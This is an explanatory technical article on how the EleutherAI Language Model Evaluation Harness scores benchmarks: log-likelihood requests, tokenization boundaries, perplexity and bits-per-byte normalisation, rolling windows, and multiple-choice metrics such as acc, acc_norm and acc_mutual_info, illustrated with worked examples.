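# The EleutherAI Language Model Evaluation Harness: How It Scores Different Kinds of Task

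## What does the harness do with a benchmark question?

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, also called lm-eval or the harness, is an open-source Python library that runs benchmarks on language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or texts with a rule for scoring a model on them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains the library, and many published scores come from it.

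The harness can measure the probability that a model gives to a supplied answer or to a whole document, or it can let the model write text and then grade it. All three methods rely on the model predicting the next piece of a text.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and each model comes with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that the model rates that token as more likely to come next. Logits can take any value, including negative ones, so the software turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

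$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

To write text, the software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs can produce different text. To score text that already exists, the software reads off the probability the model gave to each token in it. The harness reports the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called the log-likelihood. Log-likelihoods are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable text.

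A base model has learned only to predict text. If given only a question, it may well continue with another question, because its training text contains many lists of questions. An instruction-tuned model has had further training in following requests and will usually answer. Researchers get usable answers from base models with few-shot prompts, which place several solved examples before the real question so that the most natural continuation is another answer in the same style. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples.

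### Why one library for many benchmarks

The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the harness's code repository to 28 August 2020, three months after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. The original goal was to compare results with that paper, according to the project's package page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*. The need turned out to be more general, because researchers publish a benchmark with code that suits the models of the day, and each later team rewrites that code for its own models, changing details each time. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who had spent three years on such work as the harness's developers, liken the process to a game of telephone in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*.

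Older benchmarks also lack a standard method for prompting a model that only continues text. ARC, a set of school science questions from 2018, predates that practice, so different teams could invent different methods. With a shared codebase, a small team can run dozens of benchmarks without rebuilding each one, and anyone who knows the task name and library version can look up the exact prompt behind a score.

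Biderman and colleagues call the harness an orchestration library. They ship each benchmark with a default way of running it, but do not prescribe which benchmarks matter. When practices conflict, the default follows whatever the people who train models agree on. If they don't agree, it follows a clear official implementation, or if there is none, the habits of people who evaluate models. Trainers come first partly because they are hard to persuade to change, and partly because many never release their models in the form they report on, so outsiders who want comparable numbers have to copy their procedure. This policy is sensible for comparability, but a default chosen this way reflects common practice, which may not be the best way to measure an ability.

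The library changes often, so version numbers matter. EleutherAI (2023) released version 0.4.0 on 4 December 2023, a major refactor that let users define a task in a short configuration file. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, documented version 0.4.12 on 11 May 2026. The newest stable release as of late November 2026 was 0.4.13, signed on 31 August 2026.

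Version 0.5 exists only as a development preview, 0.5.0.dev1, and its package page carries a warning that smaller details may still change before a stable release. The online documentation already covers 0.5, so it describes features that the stable version lacks. According to the project's *Migration Guide*, task files written for 0.4 work in 0.5 without changes.

### Many wordings, one answer

If the right answer to a question is "copper", a model might write "Copper.", "Cu", "the third one", or a paragraph that considers glass, rejects it and settles on copper. A person can see at once that these answers agree, but a program that compares strings of characters cannot. The best programs for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are what the benchmark is supposed to test. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem and sort the field's responses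 to it into three groups.

The most common approach is to restrict the answers until a program can check them. Multiple-choice questions do this by fixing the possible answers in advance. Other methods force the model's output into a set format, or search it for a known reference answer such as a number. Some tasks allow a direct check, such as running code the model has written against tests. Restricting the answers changes the task. Choosing "copper" from a list of four is easier than producing it unprompted, and a model that knows the answer can still get the format wrong.

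A second approach grades the model's text automatically by how similar it is to a reference text. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the short word sequences that the two texts share. They take little compute and give repeatable results, but a correct paraphrase can share few words with the reference. Newer methods use a language model as the judge, which can handle paraphrase, but the judge makes errors of its own, and this brings back the Key Problem.

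The remaining option is human graders, who are slow and expensive and also make mistakes. Biderman and colleagues cite studies that found bias in human judgements of factual correctness. Expert training helps, but the number of experts does not grow with the number of models to test.

Most of the harness's well-known tasks limit the possible answers, so its scoring methods are mostly different ways of letting a simple program check an answer.

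### One question, from dataset to score

An ARC-style question might be "Which of these materials conducts electricity best: wood, glass, copper or rubber?" (this one is invented). The project's documentation page *Concepts & Architecture* describes the stages such a question passes through. The page covers version 0.5, but the stages come in the same order in 0.4.

The harness first loads the dataset, usually from the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for models and data. Each question is one row with named fields. In ARC's layout, the row for this question would hold:

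```
question:   Which of these materials conducts electricity best?
choices:    text:  [wood, glass, copper, rubber]
            label: [A, B, C, D]
answerKey:  C
```

A template then turns the row into a prompt. The harness's template for ARC produces "Question:" followed by the question, then "Answer:" on a new line. It leaves out the four choices, and the harness scores the text of each one separately. This is called the cloze format. In a few-shot run, the harness also puts solved examples before the question, normally from the training part of the dataset.

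The harness builds its requests from the prompt. A request, called an "instance" in the documentation, is one call to the model for a probability or for generated text. The copper question produces four requests. All four have the same context, the text that ends in "Answer:", but each has a different continuation: " wood", " glass", " copper" or " rubber". Each continuation starts with a space because tokenizers usually store a word together with the space before it.

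The requests go to a backend, the part of the harness that runs a particular kind of model. One backend runs models on the user's own hardware through Hugging Face's transformers library, and others send the requests to a company's servers. Every backend takes in strings and returns a string or a probability, and tokenization happens inside the backend. Biderman and colleagues thus treat a model and its tokenizer as a single system under test.

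For each of the four requests the backend returns a log-likelihood, plus a true-or-false flag that records whether greedy decoding would have produced exactly that continuation. Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Continuation | Log-likelihood | Probability | Greedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| " wood" | −6.2 | 0.002 | no |
| " glass" | −5.9 | 0.003 | no |
| " copper" | −1.4 | 0.247 | no |
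| " rubber" | −7.0 | 0.001 | no |

The four probabilities add up to only about a quarter. The rest is spread across everything else the model might have written after "Answer:", such as a sentence starting with "The", which is why the flag can be "no" even for copper. This doesn't affect the mark, because the mark depends only on how the four choices compare.

The harness then applies filters, which process responses before grading. ARC needs none because its responses are already numbers. Filters matter when the model writes its answer, and a typical one extracts the final number from the model's working.

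The harness then compares the result with the reference. Copper has the highest log-likelihood and is the correct choice, so the question scores 1 on acc (plain accuracy). By default, the harness also computes acc_norm, which corrects for the length of each choice. If a task runs each question several times, the harness then reduces the scores to one, for instance by keeping the first or taking a majority vote. Version 0.5 combines every step from filtering onwards in one component, the scorer, while version 0.4 has the code for these steps in separate places.

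Finally, the harness combines the scores from all the questions. For accuracy, it reports the mean and a standard error, which estimates how much the score would vary with a different sample of similar questions. Biderman and colleagues used version 0.4.2 to run GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model that EleutherAI released in 2022, on the easier half of ARC. It scored 72.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. That half has 2,376 test questions, so the score is based on about 9,500 requests. The `--log_samples` option saves the model's response and score for each question.

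### The task configuration file

Nearly everything in that walk-through that was particular to ARC comes from one short text file in YAML, a plain format for settings. The version below is adapted from the file that Biderman and colleagues print for version 0.4.2:

```yaml
task: arc_easy
output_type: multiple_choice
dataset_path: allenai/ai2_arc
dataset_name: ARC-Easy
test_split: test
training_split: train
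doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_choice: "{{choices.text}}"
doc_to_target: "{{choices.label.index(answerKey)}}"
metric_list:
  - metric: acc
  - metric: acc_norm
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

`task` is the name a user types to run the benchmark. `output_type` sets the kind of request. The two `dataset` fields locate the data, and the two `split` fields select the rows to test on and the rows that can supply few-shot examples. If a task has no training rows, the harness takes examples from the validation rows or, if there are none, from other test questions.

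In the three `doc_to_` fields, double braces mark a slot that the harness fills from the dataset row. `doc_to_text` is the prompt template, in which `\n` stands for a new line. `doc_to_choice` lists the continuations to score. `doc_to_target` identifies the correct one by looking up the position of the answer key among the labels. Counting starts from zero, so the copper question's key, C, gives position 2.

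`metric_list` names the scores to compute. The `version` under `metadata` is the task's version, which is separate from the library's. The project's *Task Configuration Reference* tells contributors to increase it whenever they make a breaking change to the file.

Changing two lines of this file produces a different test. If `doc_to_text` also lists the four choices with their letters, and `doc_to_choice` points to the letters, the same questions run in the lettered format, where the model scores "A", "B", "C" and "D". The dataset and the metric keep their names. Version 0.5 has built-in prompt formats, which a user can select on the command line by typing `arc_easy@cloze` or `arc_easy@mcqa`, without opening the file.

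### Four output types, three measurements

The `output_type` field accepts four values. The copper question used `multiple_choice`, which is shorthand for sending one log-likelihood request per choice. The plain `loglikelihood` type sends a single continuation. LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, uses this type. Because there are no other choices to compare, the harness measures accuracy differently and counts the answer as right if greedy decoding would have produced it, according to the project's *Metrics* page.

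With `loglikelihood_rolling`, the harness sends the model a whole document, such as a Wikipedia article from the WikiText collection, and measures how well the model predicts it from beginning to end. These tasks have no question or right answer. With `generate_until`, the model writes text until it produces a stop string or reaches a length limit. The harness uses this method for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then has to find the answer in the model's text.

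The four settings use three measurements: the probability of a continuation, the probability of a document, and generated text. A model running on the user's own hardware generally allows all three, but many commercial services return text without its probabilities. The LM Evaluation Harness package page lists both Anthropic's interface and OpenAI's chat interface as supporting only `generate_until`. The cloze version of ARC therefore cannot run on a model behind such an interface.

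A log-likelihood request scores a supplied answer immediately, so models that normally write out their reasoning before answering can't do so. Since version 0.4.12 the harness has blocked the use of its thinking mode with `loglikelihood` or `multiple_choice` tasks. Sutawika and colleagues note that in earlier versions the combination failed silently.

| Output type | What the harness sends | What comes back | Typical benchmark |
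|---|---|---|---|
| `loglikelihood` | One context and one continuation | The continuation's log-likelihood and the greedy flag | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) |
| `multiple_choice` | One `loglikelihood` request per choice, all with the same context | A log-likelihood and a greedy flag for each choice | ARC (school science questions) |
| `loglikelihood_rolling` | A whole document, with no separate context | The document's log-likelihood | WikiText (Wikipedia articles) |
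| `generate_until` | A context, stop strings and generation settings | The text that the model wrote | GSM8K (school mathematics problems) |

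## How does it compute the probability of a given text?

In the copper example, the backend returned a log-likelihood for each of the four materials. It computes each one by running the model once over the question and answer together and looking up the probability of each answer token. This calculation is the same in versions 0.4 and 0.5.

### Adding up the tokens

A language model predicts one token at a time, while an answer such as " stainless steel" takes at least two. The chain rule of probability connects them. The probability of a whole continuation is the probability of its first token given the context, multiplied by the probability of its second token given the context and the first token, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a context $x$ and a continuation $y$ with the $m$ tokens $y_0, \dots, y_{m-1}$:

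$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Software adds log-probabilities rather than multiplying probabilities because the product soon becomes too small to store. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 1 in 10,000, their joint probability is $10^{-400}$, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. Their log-likelihood is about −921, which can be stored easily.

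Biderman and colleagues set out the calculation in steps:

1. Join the $n$ context tokens and the $m$ continuation tokens into one sequence.
2. Drop the last token. The model predicts it from the tokens before it, and nobody needs a prediction of what comes after it.
3. Run the model once over the remaining $n + m - 1$ tokens. The output is a table of logits with one row for each position and one column for each token in the vocabulary.
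4. Turn the logits into log-probabilities with the log-softmax function, which is the logarithm of the softmax: $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$.
5. Keep the last $m$ rows. From each, take the entry for the token that actually comes next in the continuation, and add these entries up.

Each row predicts the token after its own position, so it is easy to be off by one. The project's *Custom Model Backend* guide illustrates this with ten tokens, numbered 0 to 9, of which tokens 0 to 3 are the context. The model receives tokens 0 to 8 and returns nine rows, which predict tokens 1 to 9. The backend discards the first three rows because they predict parts of the context. The first remaining row, at the position of token 3, predicts token 4, where the continuation begins.

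One forward pass is enough because the whole text already exists. These models use causal masking, so the calculation at each position uses only that token and the ones before it. The prediction after token 5 is the same whether or not tokens 6 to 9 follow in the input, so the model can compute the predictions for all positions in parallel. It can't do this when it generates text, because each prediction depends on a token it hasn't generated yet.

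### An example with three tokens

Take an invented model with a vocabulary of only five tokens, the context "The cat" and the continuation " sat down." The context has two tokens. The continuation has three: " sat", " down" and the full stop. The model receives the first four of these five tokens and returns four rows of logits:

| Position | "The" | " cat" | " sat" | " down" | "." | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
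| after "The" | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | none (predicts the context) |
| after " cat" | −1 | 0 | **3** | 1 | 2 | scores " sat" |
| after " sat" | 0 | −1 | −2 | **2** | 3 | scores " down" |
| after " down" | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | **4** | scores "." |

In the row after " cat", the exponentials of the five logits add up to 31.56, whose natural logarithm is 3.45. The log-probability of " sat" is therefore 3 − 3.45 = −0.45. The same calculation gives −1.37 for " down" and −0.05 for the full stop. The log-likelihood of the continuation is the sum of these three values, −1.87, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.15.

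This is the probability that text sampled from the model after "The cat" starts with " sat down.", whatever follows. EleutherAI interprets it in much the same way in a post on multiple-choice scoring. Strictly, the harness computes the probability of only one sequence of tokens, the one that the tokenizer produces. With a larger vocabulary, a model could also spell " down" as " do" and "wn", and the exact probability of the string would include every such spelling. In 2021, Cao and Rimell proposed adding up the probabilities of the different spellings, but Taylor and McCoy, who compared models with different tokenizers, note that this takes much more computation.

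A long prompt can exceed the number of tokens the model can process at once. The GitHub user daniellepintz (2024) published a wrapper that connects another kind of model to the harness. It cuts surplus tokens from the left, which keeps the continuation but removes the start of the prompt. In a few-shot run, that would be the first solved examples. The code prints no warning when this happens.

### Would the model have written this text?

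Along with the log-likelihood, the backend returns the true-or-false flag from the copper example, which the code calls `is_greedy`. The flag is true if every token of the continuation has the highest logit in its row. In the cat example, " sat" has the highest logit in its row, but " down" has a logit of 2 and the full stop in the same row has 3. Greedy decoding would therefore have produced "The cat sat.", so the flag is false.

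The backend doesn't have to generate any text for this check. If the first token of the continuation has the highest logit, greedy decoding would pick it, so the model computes the next row of logits from the same text that greedy decoding would have produced. The same holds for each later token until there is a mismatch. The rows after a mismatch are computed from text that greedy decoding would not have produced, but they can't change the result because one mismatch already makes the flag false.

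The flag covers only the tokens in the continuation. It is true for " copper" even if the model would have generated " copper wire".

The log-likelihood only sometimes determines the flag. If a continuation has a probability above one half, the flag is always true, because each token must also have a probability above one half and is therefore the top choice. Below that, the flag can be true or false. For example, a token with a probability of 0.1 can be the top choice if the rest is spread over thousands of other tokens, but a token with 0.4 isn't the top choice if another has 0.5.

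### Accuracy and perplexity on LAMBADA

LAMBADA uses both returned values. According to TensorFlow's *lambada* page, it consists of passages from novels, and people can guess the last word of each passage after reading the whole passage, but not after reading only its last sentence. The test set has 5,153 passages. In each request, the last word is the continuation and the rest of the passage is the context.

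The greedy flags give the accuracy, and the log-likelihoods give a second score, perplexity, which the harness computes by averaging over the $K$ passages, changing the sign and taking the exponential:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(y_k \mid x_k)\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the last words of three passages probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, and the flag is true for the first two. Accuracy is 67%. The mean log-likelihood is −2.30, so perplexity is 10, the score a model would get if it gave every last word a probability of one in ten. Lower perplexity is better. If the lowest probability falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, perplexity rises to 46, but accuracy stays at 67% because it depends only on whether the model's top choice was right.

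Here the harness averages over passages, so each last word counts once, however many tokens it takes. The code for version 0.5 computes the standard errors of the two scores differently. For accuracy, it uses an exact formula, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of passages. It estimates the standard error of perplexity by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the passages, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the result varies.

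### Where the context ends and the continuation begins

The derivation assumed that the context and the continuation each have their own tokens, so that a backend could tokenize them separately and join the results, but tokenizers don't guarantee this. Suppose a prompt ends in "Answer: ", with a space after the colon, and the continuation is "copper". If the two are tokenized separately, the space becomes its own token and "copper" follows without a space. If they are joined first, most tokenizers would produce the single token " copper". Training text often contains " copper" as one token but hardly ever a lone space followed by "copper", so the model gives the separated version a low probability, even if it would have completed the sentence correctly.

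The harness avoids most of these cases by moving any spaces at the end of the context to the start of the continuation. The project's *LM Base Class* page gives this as the convention, and the continuations in the copper example already follow it. Biderman and colleagues also avoid ending the prompts in their own tasks with spaces, so the harness rarely has to move any. The space before an answer letter raises the same problem.

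After moving the spaces, the backend tokenizes the joined text. It also tokenizes the context alone to count its tokens, then skips that many tokens in the joined sequence and treats the rest as the continuation. This works whenever a new token starts where the continuation starts. In English, one nearly always does, since most tokenizers begin a new token at a space.

In some other kinds of text, a word can end in the middle of a token. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) examines prompts that end at such a point, which the paper calls the partial token problem. In Chinese, 是 means "is" and 一个 means "a", but some tokenizers have a single token for 是一个. In the training text, the model almost never saw 是 as a separate token followed by 一个, because the tokenizer merged the two whenever they occurred together. When a model was asked to repeat a phrase and the prompt ended at 是, it failed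 to continue with 一个. The paper shows similar failures in German, where a model did not complete "Ei" (egg) to "Eigelb" (egg yolk), and in computer code.

Moving spaces can't help with text that has none. Counting tokens can make things worse, as it does in the code by daniellepintz. If the context is 是 and the continuation is 一个, the joined text is one token and the context alone is also one token. No tokens are left to score, so the backend stops with an error. A longer continuation can be scored wrongly without any error. If the joined text is 是一个人 ("is a person") and its tokens are 是一个 and 人, the code scores only 人, directly after 是, and leaves out 一个. This describes code from February 2024. The risk of such errors is a reason to check the tokens at the boundary when using a log-likelihood score in a language written without spaces.

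One proposed remedy is token healing, in which the software removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model choose again among all tokens that start with the same characters. Another is to vary how the tokenizer splits words during training, so that the model learns to handle unusual splits. Biderman and colleagues leave the question of which remedy is most practical to future work.

### When there is no context

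A model can only predict a token if at least one token comes before it, so when the context is empty, the harness puts a special token in front of the text. This is usually the model's beginning-of-sequence token or, for a model without one, the end-of-text token that separates documents in the training data. The user can choose a different token. The log-likelihood of "The cat sat down." with no context is then its log-probability as the opening of a new document.

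Some texts already start with the special token. The version 0.5 code on the *LM Base Class* page checks for this and, if it finds the token, uses it as the context and scores the rest. The February 2024 wrapper doesn't check, so with a tokenizer that adds a start token automatically, the wrapper would score that token as if it were part of the text.

### Whole documents

Empty contexts matter most for `loglikelihood_rolling`, where the harness scores every token of a document. The backend still returns a pair of values, but the greedy flag is always false because the backend doesn't compute it for documents.

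Other libraries also distinguish scoring a document from scoring an answer. Inspect, an evaluation library from the UK AI Security Institute, has one scorer that covers every token of a text, for benchmarks such as WikiText, and another that covers only the target after a prompt. UK AISI's *Perplexity* page describes the second as the counterpart of the harness's `loglikelihood`. Both scorers need the probabilities of input tokens, which only two of the services Inspect supports can return.

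A total log-likelihood falls as a text gets longer, so a useful score has to be an average. The usual one is token perplexity. If $L$ is the total log-likelihood of all the documents and $N$ is the total number of tokens in them:

$$\text{token perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{L}{N}\right)$$

A model that gave every token a probability of one in twelve would have a perplexity of 12. People therefore often read perplexity as the number of equally likely options at each step.

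Token perplexity isn't a fair way to compare models with different tokenizers, because $N$ depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models each give a 4,500-byte document a total log-likelihood of −2,500. They predict the document equally well. Model A's tokenizer splits it into 1,000 tokens, so the average is −2.5 per token and the perplexity is 12.2. Model B's tokenizer splits it into 1,250 tokens, so the average is −2.0 and the perplexity is 7.4. Model B's perplexity is lower only because the same total is divided by a larger number of tokens.

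The solution is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Word perplexity divides by the number of words, which the harness finds by splitting the text at spaces, and byte perplexity divides by the number of bytes. A byte is the basic unit in which computers store text. In the common UTF-8 encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three. Bits per byte also divides by the number of bytes $B$, but leaves out the exponential and converts from natural logarithms to base 2:

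$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{L}{B \ln 2}$$

For the example, this is 2,500 / (4,500 × 0.693) = 0.80 for both models. If the document has 750 words, the full set of scores is:

| Measure | Calculation | Model A (1,000 tokens) | Model B (1,250 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token perplexity | $\exp(-L/N)$ | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Word perplexity | $\exp(-L/750)$ | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Byte perplexity | $\exp(-L/4500)$ | 1.74 | 1.74 |
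| Bits per byte | $-L/(4500 \ln 2)$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Bits per byte measures how much a model's predictions could compress a text. A compression program that used either model's predictions could store the document in about 3,607 bits, or 451 bytes, a tenth of its original size.

The main definition of bits per byte in Biderman and colleagues has a misprint. It contains two minus signs, which cancel out, so it would give −0.80 here. The alternative form that they print below it is correct. It multiplies the base-2 logarithm of token perplexity by the number of tokens per byte. For model A, that is 3.61 × 1,000 / 4,500 = 0.80. The harness's code also has the correct sign.

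Taylor and McCoy measured how much the tokenizer matters. They used llama.cpp to run models from five families on the WikiText-2 articles. Llama 3's tokenizer split the text into 288,768 tokens, while Mixtral's split it into 328,704, or 13.8% more. They then recalculated each model's perplexity by dividing its total log-likelihood by Llama 3's token count, which removes the effect of the tokenizer in the same way as dividing by bytes.

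Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity rose 21.6% with the adjustment, from 4.10 to 4.99, while that of Gemma 3 27B, a model from 2025, rose from 4.74 to 4.90. This put Gemma slightly ahead, although Mixtral had been well ahead on the raw figures. The tokenizer alone reversed the order of the two models, so token perplexities are only comparable between models that share a tokenizer.

Biderman and colleagues therefore report word perplexity, byte perplexity and bits per byte in the harness. The project's *Scoring & Metrics* page lists these three as defaults for document tasks, along with `perplexity`. In the 0.5 code, `perplexity` uses the LAMBADA formula, which divides by the number of items. This makes sense for single words but not for documents. For the 4,500-byte example, it would give $e^{2500}$, a number with more than a thousand digits.

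For the other three measures, the harness adds up the log-likelihoods and the lengths over all documents before dividing, so a 10,000-byte article has ten times the weight of a 1,000-byte one. Version 0.5 also has a metric named `bpb`, which differs from `bits_per_byte` because it applies the bits-per-byte formula to the correct answer of each question and then takes an unweighted average over the questions.

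### Documents longer than the model can process

A model's context length is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. If a `loglikelihood` request exceeds it, the backend cuts off the start of the prompt. A `loglikelihood_rolling` request has to score every token, so the backend splits a long document into windows, scores each one separately and adds up the results.

The *LM Base Class* page shows the split for a document of ten tokens, numbered 0 to 9, and a model with a context length of four:

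| Window | Tokens the model receives | Tokens the harness scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | special token, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8, 9 |

The harness scores each token exactly once. Only two tokens remain for the last window, so the backend fills the rest of the window with earlier tokens. Tokens 5, 6 and 7 provide context, and the harness doesn't score the predictions for tokens 6 and 7 again.

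Biderman and colleagues describe the windows as non-overlapping. In their example, a model with a context length of 2,048 processes a document of 4,500 tokens, and the last window contains only the remaining 404 tokens. The documentation describes the same split, except that the last window would also contain 1,644 earlier tokens. The first scored token in that window would then have 1,645 tokens before it, instead of one in the paper's version. The wrapper by daniellepintz calls the harness's splitting function, whose output matches the documentation. "Non-overlapping" is therefore accurate for the scored tokens and for the input of every window but the last.

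The model predicts less accurately at the start of each window because it has little context there. In the ten-token example, it predicts token 3 from the special token and three others, but token 4 from token 3 alone. In a real document, it might have to continue a sentence without seeing the subject, or predict a person's name without the page that introduced it. Press and colleagues called this the "early token curse" in 2020. It raises every model's perplexity, but more for models with a short context length, because they need more windows. A text of 100,000 tokens has 49 window starts at a context length of 2,048 and 4 at 32,768. This difference can account for part of a long-context model's lower perplexity.

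Press and colleagues proposed a sliding window as the answer. Each window moves forward by a fixed number of tokens, the stride, which is smaller than the window. The harness would then score only the new tokens at the end of each window and use the rest as context. With a stride of two, the ten-token document splits like this:

| Window | Tokens the model receives | Tokens to score |
|---|---|---|
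| 1 | special token, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6, 7 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8, 9 |

The model now predicts token 4 from three preceding tokens instead of one, and every later token from at least three. This requires more windows and therefore more computation. Biderman and colleagues kept the split that needs less computation as a compromise, and point out that the problem shrinks as context lengths grow. If a document fits into one window, the model is short of context only at the document's beginning.

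The harness scores every document separately, so that cold start happens once per document. Some other programs join the documents into one text before splitting it, so the opening words of a document have the end of the previous one as context. Two programs can therefore report different perplexities for the same model and documents, even if both divide by the number of bytes.

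## How does it mark a multiple-choice answer right or wrong?

In a multiple-choice task, as in the copper question, the harness takes the choice with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to state one. The harness then compares that choice with the answer key.

A choice usually has a lower log-likelihood if it is long or contains unusual words, even when it is correct. The harness therefore has several rules for turning log-likelihoods into an answer, and they can give different answers to the same question.

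### From log-likelihoods to an answer

Let $\ell_i = \log P(a_i \mid x)$ be the log-likelihood of choice $a_i$ after the prompt $x$. Each rule computes a score for every choice and takes the choice with the highest score:

| Metric | Score of choice $i$ | What the rule corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| `acc` | $\ell_i$ | nothing |
| `acc_norm` | $\ell_i / C_i$, where $C_i$ is the number of characters in the choice | length |
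| `acc_bytes` | $\ell_i / B_i$, where $B_i$ is the number of bytes in the choice | length |
| `acc_mutual_info` | $\ell_i - \log P(a_i)$ | how probable the choice is without the question |

These formulas match the version 0.5 code in the LM Evaluation Harness documentation. If two choices tie, the code picks the one listed first.

For `acc_mutual_info`, the harness sends an extra request for each choice to get $P(a_i)$, the choice's probability without the question. According to Biderman and colleagues, the context for this request can be an empty string, a beginning-of-sequence token or a placeholder such as "Answer:". The score is the pointwise mutual information, $\log \left( P(a_i \mid x) / P(a_i) \right)$, which measures how much the question raises the probability of the choice.

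The 0.5 code also has a stricter metric, `exact_match_mc`, which uses the greedy flag. It is 1 only if greedy decoding would have produced the correct choice word for word. The copper question scores 1 on `acc` and 0 on `exact_match_mc`.

Plain accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. If the correct answer is "no" for 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a model that always prefers "no" has an accuracy of 90%. For such tasks, the harness can compute the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for this model and 1 for a perfect one. It can also compute F1, which combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Both metrics treat the choice with the highest raw log-likelihood as the model's answer, so neither corrects for length.

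### One question, three answers

Suppose a question describes an animal purring in a doorway and asks what it is. The log-likelihoods in this example are invented, and bold type marks the highest score under each rule:

| Choice | With the question ($\ell_i$) | Without the question | Characters | `acc` | `acc_norm` | `acc_mutual_info` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | −6 | −5 | 5 | **−6** | −1.20 | −1 |
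| "a small brown dog" | −12 | −13 | 17 | −12 | **−0.71** | +1 |
| "a tall cat" | −9 | −15 | 10 | −9 | −0.90 | **+6** |

The model and its probabilities are the same under all three metrics, but its answer is "a dog" under `acc`, "a small brown dog" under `acc_norm` and "a tall cat" under `acc_mutual_info`. If the correct answer is "a tall cat", the question scores 0 on the first two metrics and 1 on `acc_mutual_info`.

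"A dog" has the highest raw score because it is a short and common phrase, even though the question multiplies its probability by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. The question makes "a tall cat" about 400 times more likely ($e^6$), but its probability was so low to begin with that it is still less likely than "a dog". "A small brown dog" has the lowest total log-likelihood, but the best average because the total is divided by 17 characters.

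If the correct answer had been "a small brown dog", only `acc_norm` would have scored the model as correct, so the example doesn't show that mutual information is the best rule.

### Why the harness does not divide by tokens

Dividing by the number of tokens looks like the natural way to correct for length, because the log-likelihood is a sum over tokens. If choice $a_i$ has $m_i$ tokens, its score is

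$$s_i = \frac{\ell_i}{m_i}$$

Leo Gao wrote in a 2021 post for EleutherAI that OpenAI used this rule for most tasks in the GPT-3 paper. Biderman and colleagues add that the paper alternated between this rule and raw log-likelihoods.

As with token perplexity, the result depends on the tokenizer, so two models could give every string the same probability and still get different marks. In the animal example, suppose each word is one token. The three choices then have two, four and three tokens, and all score −3. If the tokenizer splits "brown" into two tokens, "a small brown dog" rises to −12/5 = −2.4 and wins. If it splits "tall" instead, "a tall cat" rises to −9/4 = −2.25 and wins.

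According to Gao's post, the harness leaves the rule out because one of the library's design principles is that no task should depend on the tokenizer. On tasks where OpenAI divided by the number of tokens, the harness therefore computes a different score from the one in the GPT-3 paper.

The choice of scoring rule matters less when the texts have nearly the same length. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models score a grammatical sentence such as "The boy hurt himself" above an ungrammatical one such as "The boy hurt herself". They summed log-probabilities and report that other scoring metrics did not substantively change their conclusions.

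### Characters or bytes?

Characters and bytes are both properties of the text, so dividing by either would satisfy the design principle. EleutherAI sources differ on which one `acc_norm` uses. Gao's post lists it under byte-length normalisation, but the same entry describes the result as an average per character. Biderman and colleagues also say it divides by bytes. The 0.5 code divides by characters and has `acc_bytes` as a separate metric.

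The difference is older than version 0.5. Hugging Face hosts a copy of the harness's 0.4-series code from September 2025, in which the class for multiple-choice tasks measures each choice with Python's `len` function, which counts the characters in a string. The class adds a space before each choice when it builds the request but leaves that space out of the length, so "A dog" counts as five characters, as in the table above.

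The two counts are equal for plain English text, which may be why the discrepancy lasted. They differ in other scripts, but this alone doesn't change which choice scores highest. If every choice consists only of three-byte Chinese characters, `acc_bytes` divides each score by three times as much as `acc_norm` does, so the choices stay in the same order.

The order can change when the choices mix scripts. Suppose a biology question in Chinese asks which molecule stores genetic information, and two of the choices are "DNA" and 蛋白质 (protein). Both have three characters, but "DNA" has three bytes and 蛋白质 has nine. With invented log-likelihoods:

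| Choice | Log-likelihood | Characters | Bytes | Per character (`acc_norm`) | Per byte (`acc_bytes`) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | −3 | 3 | 3 | **−1.00** | −1.00 |
| 蛋白质 | −6 | 3 | 9 | −2.00 | **−0.67** |

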